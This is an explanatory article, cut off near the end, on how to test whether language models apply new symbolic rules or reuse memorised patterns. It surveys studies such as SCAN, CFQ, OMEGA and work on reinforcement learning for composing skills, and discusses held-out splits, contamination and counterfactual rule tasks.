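# Testing whether language models apply new symbolic rules or reuse memorised patterns

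## What a correct answer can come from

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Researchers often test these models with tasks that follow a fixed rule, such as reversing a string of letters or turning a command into a list of moves. A model can reach a correct answer in at least three ways. It may have combined rules it met in training, applied a rule that was new to it, or repeated a memorised pattern that happens to fit. All three can produce the same answer, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will handle a less familiar question.

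### What a model learns and what a prompt tells it

Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its simple processing units affect one another. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of material from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. Large models routinely process trillions of tokens, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025).

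In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. Developers could easily add string puzzles to this training.

A prompt is the text a user gives to the trained model. It can contain an instruction, a rule, worked examples and the question. The model can pick up a task from the examples while its weights stay the same, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

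The prompt and the model's training are not fully separate sources of a correct answer, because a model can follow a rule stated in English only if it has already learned English in training. Given "Reverse this string", the model relies on training for the whole procedure, whereas "write the letters from last to first" requires it to know only what each word means. No test of a new rule can exclude the effects of training, but a tester can at least make sure that the rule itself came from the prompt.

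### Four rules for strings of letters

A symbolic rule is an exact procedure over discrete symbols whose output a program can compute and check. Suppose that developers train a small model on three of them, its seen rules:

- R reverses the string, so "bcde" becomes "edcb".
- D doubles the last letter, so "bcde" becomes "bcdee".
- S moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, with z becoming a, so "bcde" becomes "cdef".

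Composition means applying two or more rules together, so that the result depends on each rule and often on their order. R followed by D turns "bcde" into "edcbb", while D followed by R gives "eedcb". R and S turn "bcde" into "fedc" in either order, so an item with that pair cannot show whether the model followed the order.

Another rule, X, swaps the first and last letters of a string. X is new for this model in a strong sense, because it never appears in the training data and no combination of R, D and S produces it. X preserves the string's length. D lengthens the string and neither R nor S shortens it, so a combination that matches X can't include D. R and S alone can only keep the letters in order or reverse them, with every letter shifted by the same amount. X turns "bcde" into "ecdb", which is neither.

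For a shorter string, "bcd", the correct answer under X is "dcb". R gives the same answer, so a model that ignored the instruction and reversed the string would get full marks. The string "bcde" makes a discriminating item, one on which the rival explanations predict different answers, because X gives "ecdb" and R gives "edcb". Not every four-letter string discriminates, since "bccd" becomes "dccb" under both rules. X and R agree whenever the letters between the first and the last read the same in both directions, which is always the case in strings of up to three letters.

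*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) contains an example of this coincidence. It uses a large set of string-editing instructions in which functions named "reverse", "echo" and "swap" match R, D and X. (Its "shift" moves the first symbol to the end and is unrelated to S.) One of its illustrations of "swap" turns F G H into H G F, which "reverse" would also do. No score depends on this illustration, but the starting strings in the data have at most five symbols, so the two functions could give the same result on many items.

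### Patterns that imitate a rule

A surface pattern is a regularity in wording, symbols or format that predicts the answer without the model applying the rule. For example, "Start with the last letter of the string" gets the first letter right under both R and X. Familiar wording can also be enough to predict the answer, as with well-known riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer comes from counting days.

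Nine language models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human adults solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. Memorisation seems to explain a good part of the models' results. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, some models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail on the altered version.

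None of the models ran in its extended reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so the scores may understate what the models can do in that mode. The models also differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered most of the altered riddles as written.

### What each explanation predicts

To tell these explanations apart, testers need items that the model has not seen. A held-out test uses items of a kind that the developers kept out of training, and its score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what they kept out. A test that holds out every item combining R with D is much harder than one that holds out only some strings for R.

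Suppose the small model's training covered each of R, D and S alone, and every pair except R with D. The table gives the expected answers for the string "bcde".

| Explanation | Familiar item: R | Held-out combination: R, then D | New rule: X, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model combines seen rules | "edcb", correct | "edcbb", correct | Something that R, D and S can build, such as "edcb"; wrong |
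| The model applies a new rule as stated | "edcb", correct if the prompt states R | "edcbb", correct if the prompt spells out both steps; otherwise no firm prediction | "ecdb", correct |
| The model repeats a memorised pattern | "edcb", correct if training held this item or a close relative | Probably a familiar answer such as "edcb", with D ignored; wrong | Probably "edcb", out of habit; wrong |

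The familiar item cannot distinguish between the rows, because every row allows the correct answer. Success on the held-out combination counts against memorised patterns. Success on X counts against both memorised patterns and the recombination of seen rules. Failure on X is ambiguous, because a model that can only combine R, D and S and a model that relies on memorised patterns may both answer "edcb". The held-out combination can help distinguish those two models.

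The predictions in the bottom row are the least firm, because they depend on which pattern the model has memorised. They can be proved wrong only if the tester names the suspected pattern beforehand, rather than finding one to match the errors afterwards. A single model may also fit more than one row. For example, it might combine rules on short strings but reuse memorised patterns on long ones.

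### Seen by which model?

Whether a rule is new depends on what a particular model was trained on. For a small model, whoever assembled the training data can search it to check. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model of only 5.7 million weights on 82,908 sets of puzzles in which coloured shapes on a grid move, turn, flip, grow or change colour. They know exactly what was new to the model because they kept the combinations of changes in the final test questions out of the training questions. For example, the model practised moving, rotating and reflecting a shape all at once, and was then tested on moving, rotating and extending one.

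Nobody outside the company can say as much about a typical frontier model (one of the most capable general models at a given date), which researchers usually test by prompting alone. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness each year, lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed some indicators and added companies that year.

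So testers have to guess whether a model has seen a rule before. Although X is new to the small model, a frontier model has almost certainly been trained on it many times, because swapping the first and last characters of a string is a standard exercise for beginning programmers.

Pre-training can spoil a held-out test even when its designers controlled every example in the task itself. Some tests of composition show the model a word in only one kind of sentence and then test it on that word in others. If the word is ordinary English, a pre-trained model has already seen it in many kinds of sentences. In an experiment in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), pre-trained models scored much lower when such words were replaced with ones absent from their pre-training data, while models trained from scratch did about as well as before. This suggests that the original scores overstated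 how well the pre-trained models could generalise, although part of the drop may have occurred because unfamiliar words are harder for those models to process.

### Where the question comes from

The underlying dispute is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl", for example, also understands "the girl loves John". Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, could learn any one page and know nothing of the rest. If the mind builds sentences from reusable parts, that explains why people who understand one of the two sentences also understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks, which include today's language models, offered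 no such explanation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, which good behaviour alone does not supply. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with just four sentences, made from two names and one verb. A list of the four would handle the language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider the challenge unmet. Griffiths and colleagues read the recent evidence differently. They think that large models now combine familiar parts well enough to undermine Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, and that humans, who also make mistakes, were never perfectly systematic.

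*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, which became a standard test in this argument. SCAN contains 20,910 commands in a simplified English with a 13-word vocabulary, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then a leading design for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended heavily on which commands were held back for testing.

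| Commands kept out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing the command "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself many times, along with every combination for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk twice". They then had to carry out "jump twice", and they almost never could. A network that had learned a general rule for "twice" would have succeeded without seeing "jump" in any combination. Lake and Baroni suggest that the networks did much better on "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump" by itself. Adding eight combined "jump"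 commands to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

Small networks trained from scratch still fail this way. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind current language models, had zero accuracy on the "jump" test under all four training schedules.

Large pre-trained models have been able to solve SCAN for some time. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) got 99.7% on the long commands from a version of GPT-3 with no extra training, compared with 16.7% from an ordinary prompt with worked examples. Their method first had the model break each command into shorter ones, and its 14 worked examples of translating commands into actions covered the meaning of everything in SCAN's vocabulary. The recurrent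 networks had to learn those meanings from data, whereas GPT-3 was given them in the prompt. SCAN had also been public for years, so some of the commands may have been in GPT-3's training data, a problem known as contamination that needs separate checks. GPT-3's 99.7% and the recurrent networks' 20.8% are therefore scores on the same commands but not on the same task.

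## Testing whether a model combines rules it has seen

A model that can combine rules it has seen should handle combinations it has never practised. To test this, researchers train the model on each rule alone, or check that it already knows each one. They also train it on some combinations and hold out others, making sure the training combinations still include every rule in every position. Then they test the model on the held-out combinations, as Mondorf and colleagues did with their grid puzzles.

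The check on single rules matters because a model that can't do D will fail at R followed by D even if it can combine rules. The check should use the kind of string that the rule will receive in the combination. For instance, when R follows D, it has to reverse a string one letter longer than the original. A model that has only reversed four-letter strings may fail there because of the length, not the combination. The test prompt should name the rules without describing them, so that the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

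### Choosing a pair to hold out

R, D and S form nine ordered pairs. Applied to "bcde", they give:

| First rule | Then R | Then D | Then S |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | "bcde" | "edcbb" | "fedc" |
| D | "eedcb" | "bcdeee" | "cdeff" |
| S | "fedc" | "cdeff" | "defg" |

R and S give the same result in either order for any string, and so do D and S. If a tester holds out S then R but leaves R then S in training, the instruction is new, but the model has already been trained on the same function. The three pairs that repeat a rule avoid this problem, but they test repetition more than combination, and a model can get R then R right by copying the input.

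That leaves R then D and D then R, which give different results for any string with at least two different letters. Holding out both would keep R and D from appearing together in training, but order makes no difference in the seven remaining pairs, so nothing in training would show which rule to apply first. A model could read every instruction from right to left, score perfectly in training, and then answer "eedcb" to R then D. That error would come from misreading the notation, not from failing to combine the rules.

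Holding out only R then D avoids the problem, because D then R stays in training and shows the order in which to apply the rules. Training also still includes R in first position (before R and S) and D in second position (after D and S). The tester can also list the likely mistakes in advance. A model that ignores D will answer "edcb", one that ignores R will answer "bcdee", and one that applies the two rules in the order it saw in training will answer "eedcb". The correct answer, "edcbb", differs from all three, and the same is true for any string that isn't a palindrome.

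Dropping one of the rules is a common mistake. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models, most released in 2023, on rules they had to learn from worked examples in the prompt. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words", so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the individual rules made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per rule rose from 2 to 30. The models often applied just one rule, and the more examples of a rule the prompt contained, the more likely they were to apply that rule alone. Taking opposites and swapping words give the same result in either order, so this task can't show whether a model applied the rules in the right order.

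### Rules that the model has practised only alone

A harder test keeps a rule out of every training combination, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, measured how much this lowers the performance of a current small model, Qwen3.5-2B. The task was to write Bash pipelines, chains of computer commands in which each command works on the output of the one before. The model first learned 119 commands individually. It then trained on pipelines it had assembled from its own answers for the single steps, and 30 commands never appeared in these pipelines.

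On test pipelines of two to six commands, the model averaged 88% when every command had appeared in training pipelines, 73% when all but one had, and 46% when none had. The model could often use commands in pipelines after practising them only alone, so it had learned something general about building pipelines. But the drop is large enough that readers need to know what "held-out combinations" means for a given score. It can mean new pairings of rules that the model has often combined with others, or the first appearance of a rule in any combination.

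### Measuring how far the test is from the training data

With nine pairs, a tester can check the split by eye. For larger sets of rules, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, which introduced CFQ, a collection of English questions paired with database queries. They call the building blocks of a question "atoms" and their combinations "compounds". A good split keeps the atoms about equally common in training and test, so that the test contains no unfamiliar atoms, while making the compounds as different as possible.

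To compare the two sets, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and Σ is the sum over every k. The coefficient is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 − C. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the measure depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

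Suppose that 90% of the test items use R then D and 10% use D then R, and that these shares are reversed in training. Then C is 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 + 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9, or about 0.85, and the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the tester removes R then D from training, so that every training item uses D then R, C falls to 0.1^0.9, or about 0.13, and the divergence rises to 0.87.

The measure also shows a weakness in holding out only R then D. If the nine pairs are equally common, this split has the highest possible compound divergence, 1, but its atom divergence is about 0.21, because the test set never uses S and the training set uses S more than either of the other rules. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence to 0.02 or less. Holding out R then D, D then S, and S then R reduces atom divergence to zero, because each rule then makes up a third of the rule uses in both the training and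 test sets.

The compound divergence of this second split is still 1, but this is misleading because D then S and S then R each compute the same function as a combination in training. If the tester counts equivalent combinations as the same compound, the divergence drops to 0.38. The formula compares labels, so the tester should first run every combination on many strings to find the ones that always give the same output. In this split, only the score on R then D shows whether the model can produce a function it has not practised.

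Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on CFQ. Each scored above 97% when the test questions were a random sample, but averaged below 20% on splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7.

### OMEGA: combining skills in mathematics

String rules make for clean tests, but they are a long way from the problems people want models to solve. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, applied the same approach to competition-style mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator fills in a template that calls for one main strategy, and a program works out the answer. By choosing the templates, the researchers control what a model practises. Their tests depart from the practised problems along three axes, which they adapted from the philosopher Margaret Boden's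 account of creativity:

- Exploratory problems are harder versions of the practised ones. A model that has counted rectangles inside an octagon has to count them inside a dodecagon.
- Compositional problems require two skills that the model has practised separately.
- Transformative problems look like the practised ones, but the practised method fails or becomes far too laborious.

For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of moderate size, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems.

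The exploratory results were mixed. Training used only the two lowest levels of complexity. On logic puzzles, where the model began at about 30% accuracy, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on new puzzles from the trained levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the highest common factor of two numbers, accuracy on problems one level above the training levels rose from 6% to only 10%. When training covered four levels, accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

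The researchers also tested four leading models of early 2025 by prompting alone. Their scores were nearly perfect on the easiest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. Arithmetic errors explained only part of this decline. When DeepSeek-R1 got the rank of a matrix wrong, explicit calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning at the lowest level of complexity and less than 40% at the highest, while the share of guesses about the answer grew.

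On the compositional axis, the trained model improved a lot at single skills but very little at combining them. Its accuracy on polygon-rotation problems rose by almost 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were around 6 points or less. The two best settings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one practised skill with a neighbouring one. Replacing both often eliminated the gain.

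In one combination that showed no gain, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Here the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looked for real roots shared by both polynomials would find none. It would have to factor the polynomials in a different way, or realise that the method for whole numbers also works for polynomials. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. OMEGA's compositional axis therefore tests more than applying R and then D, where the instruction fully determines what to do. A model could fail because it can't combine the two skills, or because it didn't see how they bear on the problem.

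Transformative problems require a different method from the one the model practised. In one example, the model practises counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases one at a time. The test asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases doesn't work for a general n, but the model can count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed low after training, and was often zero. It improved notably in only one setting, by 10 points, and there the model still used the old method and succeeded on variants simple enough for it. In another setting, the untrained model solved 70% of the transformative matrix-rank problems, and training on the ordinary ones lowered this by 30 points.

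### Does reinforcement learning teach a model to combine?

In OMEGA's compositional settings, training contained no combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected this was why the model failed to combine its skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names such as "func_16". The model first solved problems with the definitions in view. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions (rejection fine-tuning), with the definitions deleted from the prompts so that it had to remember what each name meant.

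In a second stage, the researchers divided the functions into two groups. The model practised with one group and took its test on combinations from the other. It knew every function in the test, but this stage had never shown it those functions in combination. The results depended on what it practised and how:

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
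| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of rules also helped with another task. After this training, a model that knew the basic skills of the number game Countdown, but had never practised combining them, solved 35% of the problems that required three of them.

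Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose, as long as its training problems reward composition. Their design rules out the possibility that the model memorised particular pairs. It is less clear whether the ability to compose was new. Llama had surely read a lot of code before the experiment, and nested functions are common in code. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply a familiar notation to functions it had only just learned. The model's errors are consistent with either explanation. After training, it ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

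Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine rules but doesn't teach it from scratch. They note that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, in which results wrap around after 10 and arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers. Two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first learned from worked solutions to single problems. One version also saw two-part problems, in which the second part needs the answer to the first. Both then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the separate parts.

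The two results may be compatible. Both teams used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the others. If every attempt is wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which even a model trained only on single functions sometimes got right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts, some of them with two steps each, so the model without earlier practice may rarely have reached a correct answer.

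Shin and colleagues trained a small model on one or two string operations and then tried reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward. After a short round of fine-tuning on worked chains, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning improved it steadily.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a mathematical account of the same condition. Suppose a model takes some useful step, such as passing R's result on to D, in a share p of its attempts, and its success rate is higher by Δ when it does. The share of successful attempts that contain the step then exceeds p by p(1 − p)Δ divided by the overall success rate. For example, if p is 10% and the model succeeds in 50% of attempts with the step and 10% of attempts without it, about 36% of successful attempts contain the step,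 so rewarding success makes the step more common. If the model never takes the step, p is zero and so is the excess, however useful the step would have been.

Kong and colleagues also ran experiments with Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-function problems, then gave it the same amount of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function combinations. Accuracy on unseen four-function problems rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with single functions and to 42.6% with combinations. In another experiment, they removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning stage. Adding these functions back individually did little to improve accuracy on longer combinations that used them, but adding back combinations that contained them recovered much of the lost accuracy.

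Testers should always report scores on seen and unseen combinations separately. In this work, the model scored 91% on pairs from its training data and 30% on new pairs after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 99% and 67%. Anyone who looked only at the pairs from the training data would have concluded that fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the model's final performance.

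Training a model on combinations of skills seems to improve the single skills too, but training on single skills helps much less with combinations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had models carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. They trained some models on single operations and others on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. The models trained on sequences did about as well on single operations as the models trained only on single operations. Training on single operations gave little or no help with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

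The gap was widest on a task with separate branches whose results must be combined at the end. All the models were almost perfect on the individual operations, but those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems grew longer. The models trained on sequences also got more practice per training step, because a sequence contains more operations than a single problem. That can't explain much of the gap on the branching task, since every model had nearly mastered the operations. He and colleagues point instead to early mistakes that make everything after them wrong, and to intermediate states that may never appear in practice on single operations.

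The evidence is mixed on whether models must see combinations before reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that first learned separate skills from about 18,000 examples then benefited from reinforcement learning on composite problems, while models that started with the same number of composite examples struggled. This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that a model can learn the parts first and then learn to combine them through reinforcement learning, if that stage includes combinations.

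There is also evidence that whether a model can combine rules depends on how it learned them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. It did so partly by merging several replacements into one valid step. But this happened only if the original training had organised the replacements into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten, which means the model had already practised putting steps together.

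On balance, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at combining rules, including rules it hasn't combined before, if the training problems include combinations and the model sometimes solves them. Training on single rules alone works much less well. So when a model trained only on single rules fails to combine them, as in OMEGA, the reason may be that it wasn't trained on combinations, rather than that it couldn't learn them.

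### New structure or just more steps?

Many of these experiments test a model on longer combinations than it practised. Success shows that the model can continue for more steps, which isn't the same as combining known steps in a new way. Failure is also ambiguous, because errors accumulate as chains get longer. Of Yuan and colleagues' results, the 64% on two functions is the clearer evidence of combination, because the model had practised on problems of that length.

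Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown to separate length from structure. Players add, subtract, multiply and divide a set of numbers to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park and colleagues replaced the numbers with letters to get the solution's pattern, here A × B × C + D, and treated patterns as the same if they were algebraically equivalent, such as sums with their terms in a different order.

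To test whether models could solve longer puzzles than they had seen, researchers trained them on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested them on puzzles with five and six. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found a correct solution within 32 attempts for 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number ones. To test whether a model could produce unfamiliar structures, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A ÷ B + C + D, from training. The model still learned to produce these patterns, first the short one and then its extensions. The puzzles were no longer than those in training, so length can't account for the result.

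Before training, the model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. During training, it learned to recognise when the pattern would work.

In a design like this, a model can also practise the held-out pattern during training, because a puzzle built from one pattern may have a solution in another. For example, the numbers 6, 2 and 3 with a target of 4 make a puzzle of the form A × B ÷ C, since 6 × 2 ÷ 3 = 4. But 6 ÷ 3 + 2 is also 4, and that has the held-out form. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct solution, including this one. Testers can prevent this by listing all the solutions to each training puzzle and discarding any puzzle that has a solution of the held-out form.

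Another problem is that the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles favours addition and subtraction. A program that picks operations and numbers at random can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Discarding puzzles with targets outside 1 to 99 removes even more of those that use multiplication and division, so the average score mostly measures performance on addition and subtraction. Park and colleagues chose the pattern first and then looked for numbers to fit it, which made all patterns about equally common.

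With that bias removed, Park and colleagues could see which structures were hard. They compared four-number patterns whose last operation is division. When the model used a pattern that divides one pair of numbers by another, 88% of its solutions were correct, compared with 77% for patterns with three numbers before the division sign and one after, and 61% for patterns with one before and three after, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). They suggest that the last kind is hardest because the model has to write the division sign before working out the divisor. The differences were smaller for the largest model, which has 7 billion weights (91%, 83% and 80%). A tester who holds out a single pattern should therefore compare its score with that of an equally lopsided training pattern. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a difficult structure for a failure to combine rules.

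### Knowledge in the position where it is needed

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that the requirement to keep every rule in every position can decide the outcome. They studied questions that require two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born. The model has to answer at once, without writing down the intermediate result, "Michelle".

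Venuto and Venuto trained a small model, similar in design to GPT-2, from scratch on artificial facts about 200 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own, as "jump" does in SCAN. The model learned to answer new questions built from the 95%, but its accuracy on questions built from the other 5% stayed near zero.

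Earlier studies had suggested a reason. In models of this kind, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers use the result to look up the second. A fact that the model has seen only on its own may be available for the first lookup but not for the second. So Venuto and Venuto showed the model every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position that the second fact occupies in a two-step question. The placeholder added no information, and the model still saw no two-step questions about the 5%, but after long training it answered all such questions correctly.

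Further experiments showed that the new position was not enough on its own:

- When only the 5% appeared in the new position, the model still failed on questions about them. The facts it already knew how to combine had to appear there too.
- When only some of the 5% appeared there, the model improved only partly. In a larger version of the experiment, it did not improve at all.
- When training contained no two-step questions, the model could not answer any, even about the 95%.

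Venuto and Venuto argue that the shared position links the two groups of facts, so the model can use a procedure it learned for one group on the other. The original failure therefore came from how training presented the facts, not from an inability of this type of network to combine them.

The experiment covers only two-step questions and a small model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Michelle" and then look up her birth year as a single fact, so it matters less whether a fact comes first or second. For models that answer directly, the finding also applies to string rules. If D never comes second in training, a model may fail at R then D even though it can apply each rule alone and combine others. The tester can check whether this is the cause by adding S then D to the training data and running the test again.

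## Testing whether a model applies a new rule it is told

A model that combines rules R, D and S without mistakes may still fail to apply a new rule, X, that no sequence of them produces. To test this, the tester describes X in the prompt and checks whether the model applies it. The result is weak evidence unless the tester can show that X is new to the model and that a model ignoring the description would give a different answer. OMEGA's transformative problems also require a method the model has not practised, but the model has to find that method itself.

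### Showing that a rule is new

A closure check involves listing every operation that the seen rules can produce and checking whether the new rule is among them. Applying R twice restores the original string, and so does applying S 26 times. Because R and S give the same result in either order, any sequence of them amounts to between 0 and 25 shifts, with or without one reversal, which makes 2 × 26 = 52 operations, including the one that changes nothing. The list can leave out sequences containing D because they lengthen the string and X does not. X is not one of the 52, as its answer "ecdb" for "bcde" already showed.

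For some strings, X still gives the same output as one of the 52 operations. With four letters, this happens if the middle two are the same, as in "bccd", or if the first and last are the same, because X then changes nothing. About 7.5% of random four-letter strings (51 in 676) have this problem. The tester can compute all 52 outputs for each string and discard any string where one of them is the correct answer.

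The result also depends on which ways of combining rules the check allows, so the tester should state them. The 52 operations all act on the whole string. If the model can also apply R to part of a string, it can build X by reversing "bcde" to get "edcb" and then reversing the middle two letters to get "ecdb".

For a model trained only on R, D and S, the closure check proves that X is new, because the list of seen rules is complete. But such a model can't read a description of X in English, so it has to learn a notation for rules from examples of other rules. For example, the notation might list positions in a four-letter string, so that R is 4321 and X is 4231. If the training examples include 2134, which swaps the first two letters, and 2341, which moves the first letter to the end, then X is no longer new, because combining those two rules can produce every rearrangement of four letters.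 The closure check therefore has to cover every rule that the tester used to teach the notation.

The check proves nothing for a model trained on the web, because the tester has no complete list of the rules the model has seen. The model has also learned programming languages, whose basic operations can be combined into any rule a computer can carry out. If those operations count as seen rules, no symbolic rule can pass the check.

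### Changing what a familiar symbol means

Even with a web-trained model, the tester can create a new link between a name and an operation. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) calls tests that depart from familiar conventions in this way "counterfactual tasks".

The first control swaps the meaning of a familiar symbol. For example, the prompt might define "reverse" as "swap the first and last letters and leave the rest alone", and then ask the model to reverse "bcde". A model that applies the definition will answer "ecdb", while one that falls back on the usual meaning will answer "edcb". The second control gives a familiar operation a name that the model has rarely or never seen, such as "florp".

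| Name that the prompt gives to X | A model that uses the definition | A model that relies on the name |
|---|---|---|
| "swap ends" | "ecdb" | "ecdb" |
| "florp" | "ecdb" | No firm prediction |
| "reverse" | "ecdb" | "edcb" |

If a model scores lower with the made-up symbol "florp" than with "swap ends", the gap shows how much it depends on a helpful name. A still lower score with "reverse" shows the further harm done by a misleading name. A tester who uses only "reverse" can't tell whether a failing model was unable to apply the new definition or could apply it but fell back on the word's usual meaning. Testing an unfamiliar symbol as well separates these cases, provided that the model can process it, which is doubtful for symbols that barely occurred in training.

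In both controls, the model may already be very familiar with the operation. Success therefore shows that the model can follow a definition given in the prompt, which is a weaker result than carrying out an operation that is new to it.

### A programming language with altered rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied both controls to C*, a cut-down version of the C programming language. In the main task of its test set, PLSemanticsBench, a model receives the complete rules for running C* programs, one solved example and a program. The model must predict the final value of every variable, and a single wrong value makes the answer wrong.

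In the swapped version, operators exchange meanings in pairs, such as plus with minus, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". If x is 7, the line "y = x + 2" sets y to 5 instead of the usual 9. In the unfamiliar version, characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace all the operators and keywords, including "if" and "while". The prompts included instructions to use only the supplied rules and to assume they were correct, so a model had no good reason to treat the swaps as typing errors.

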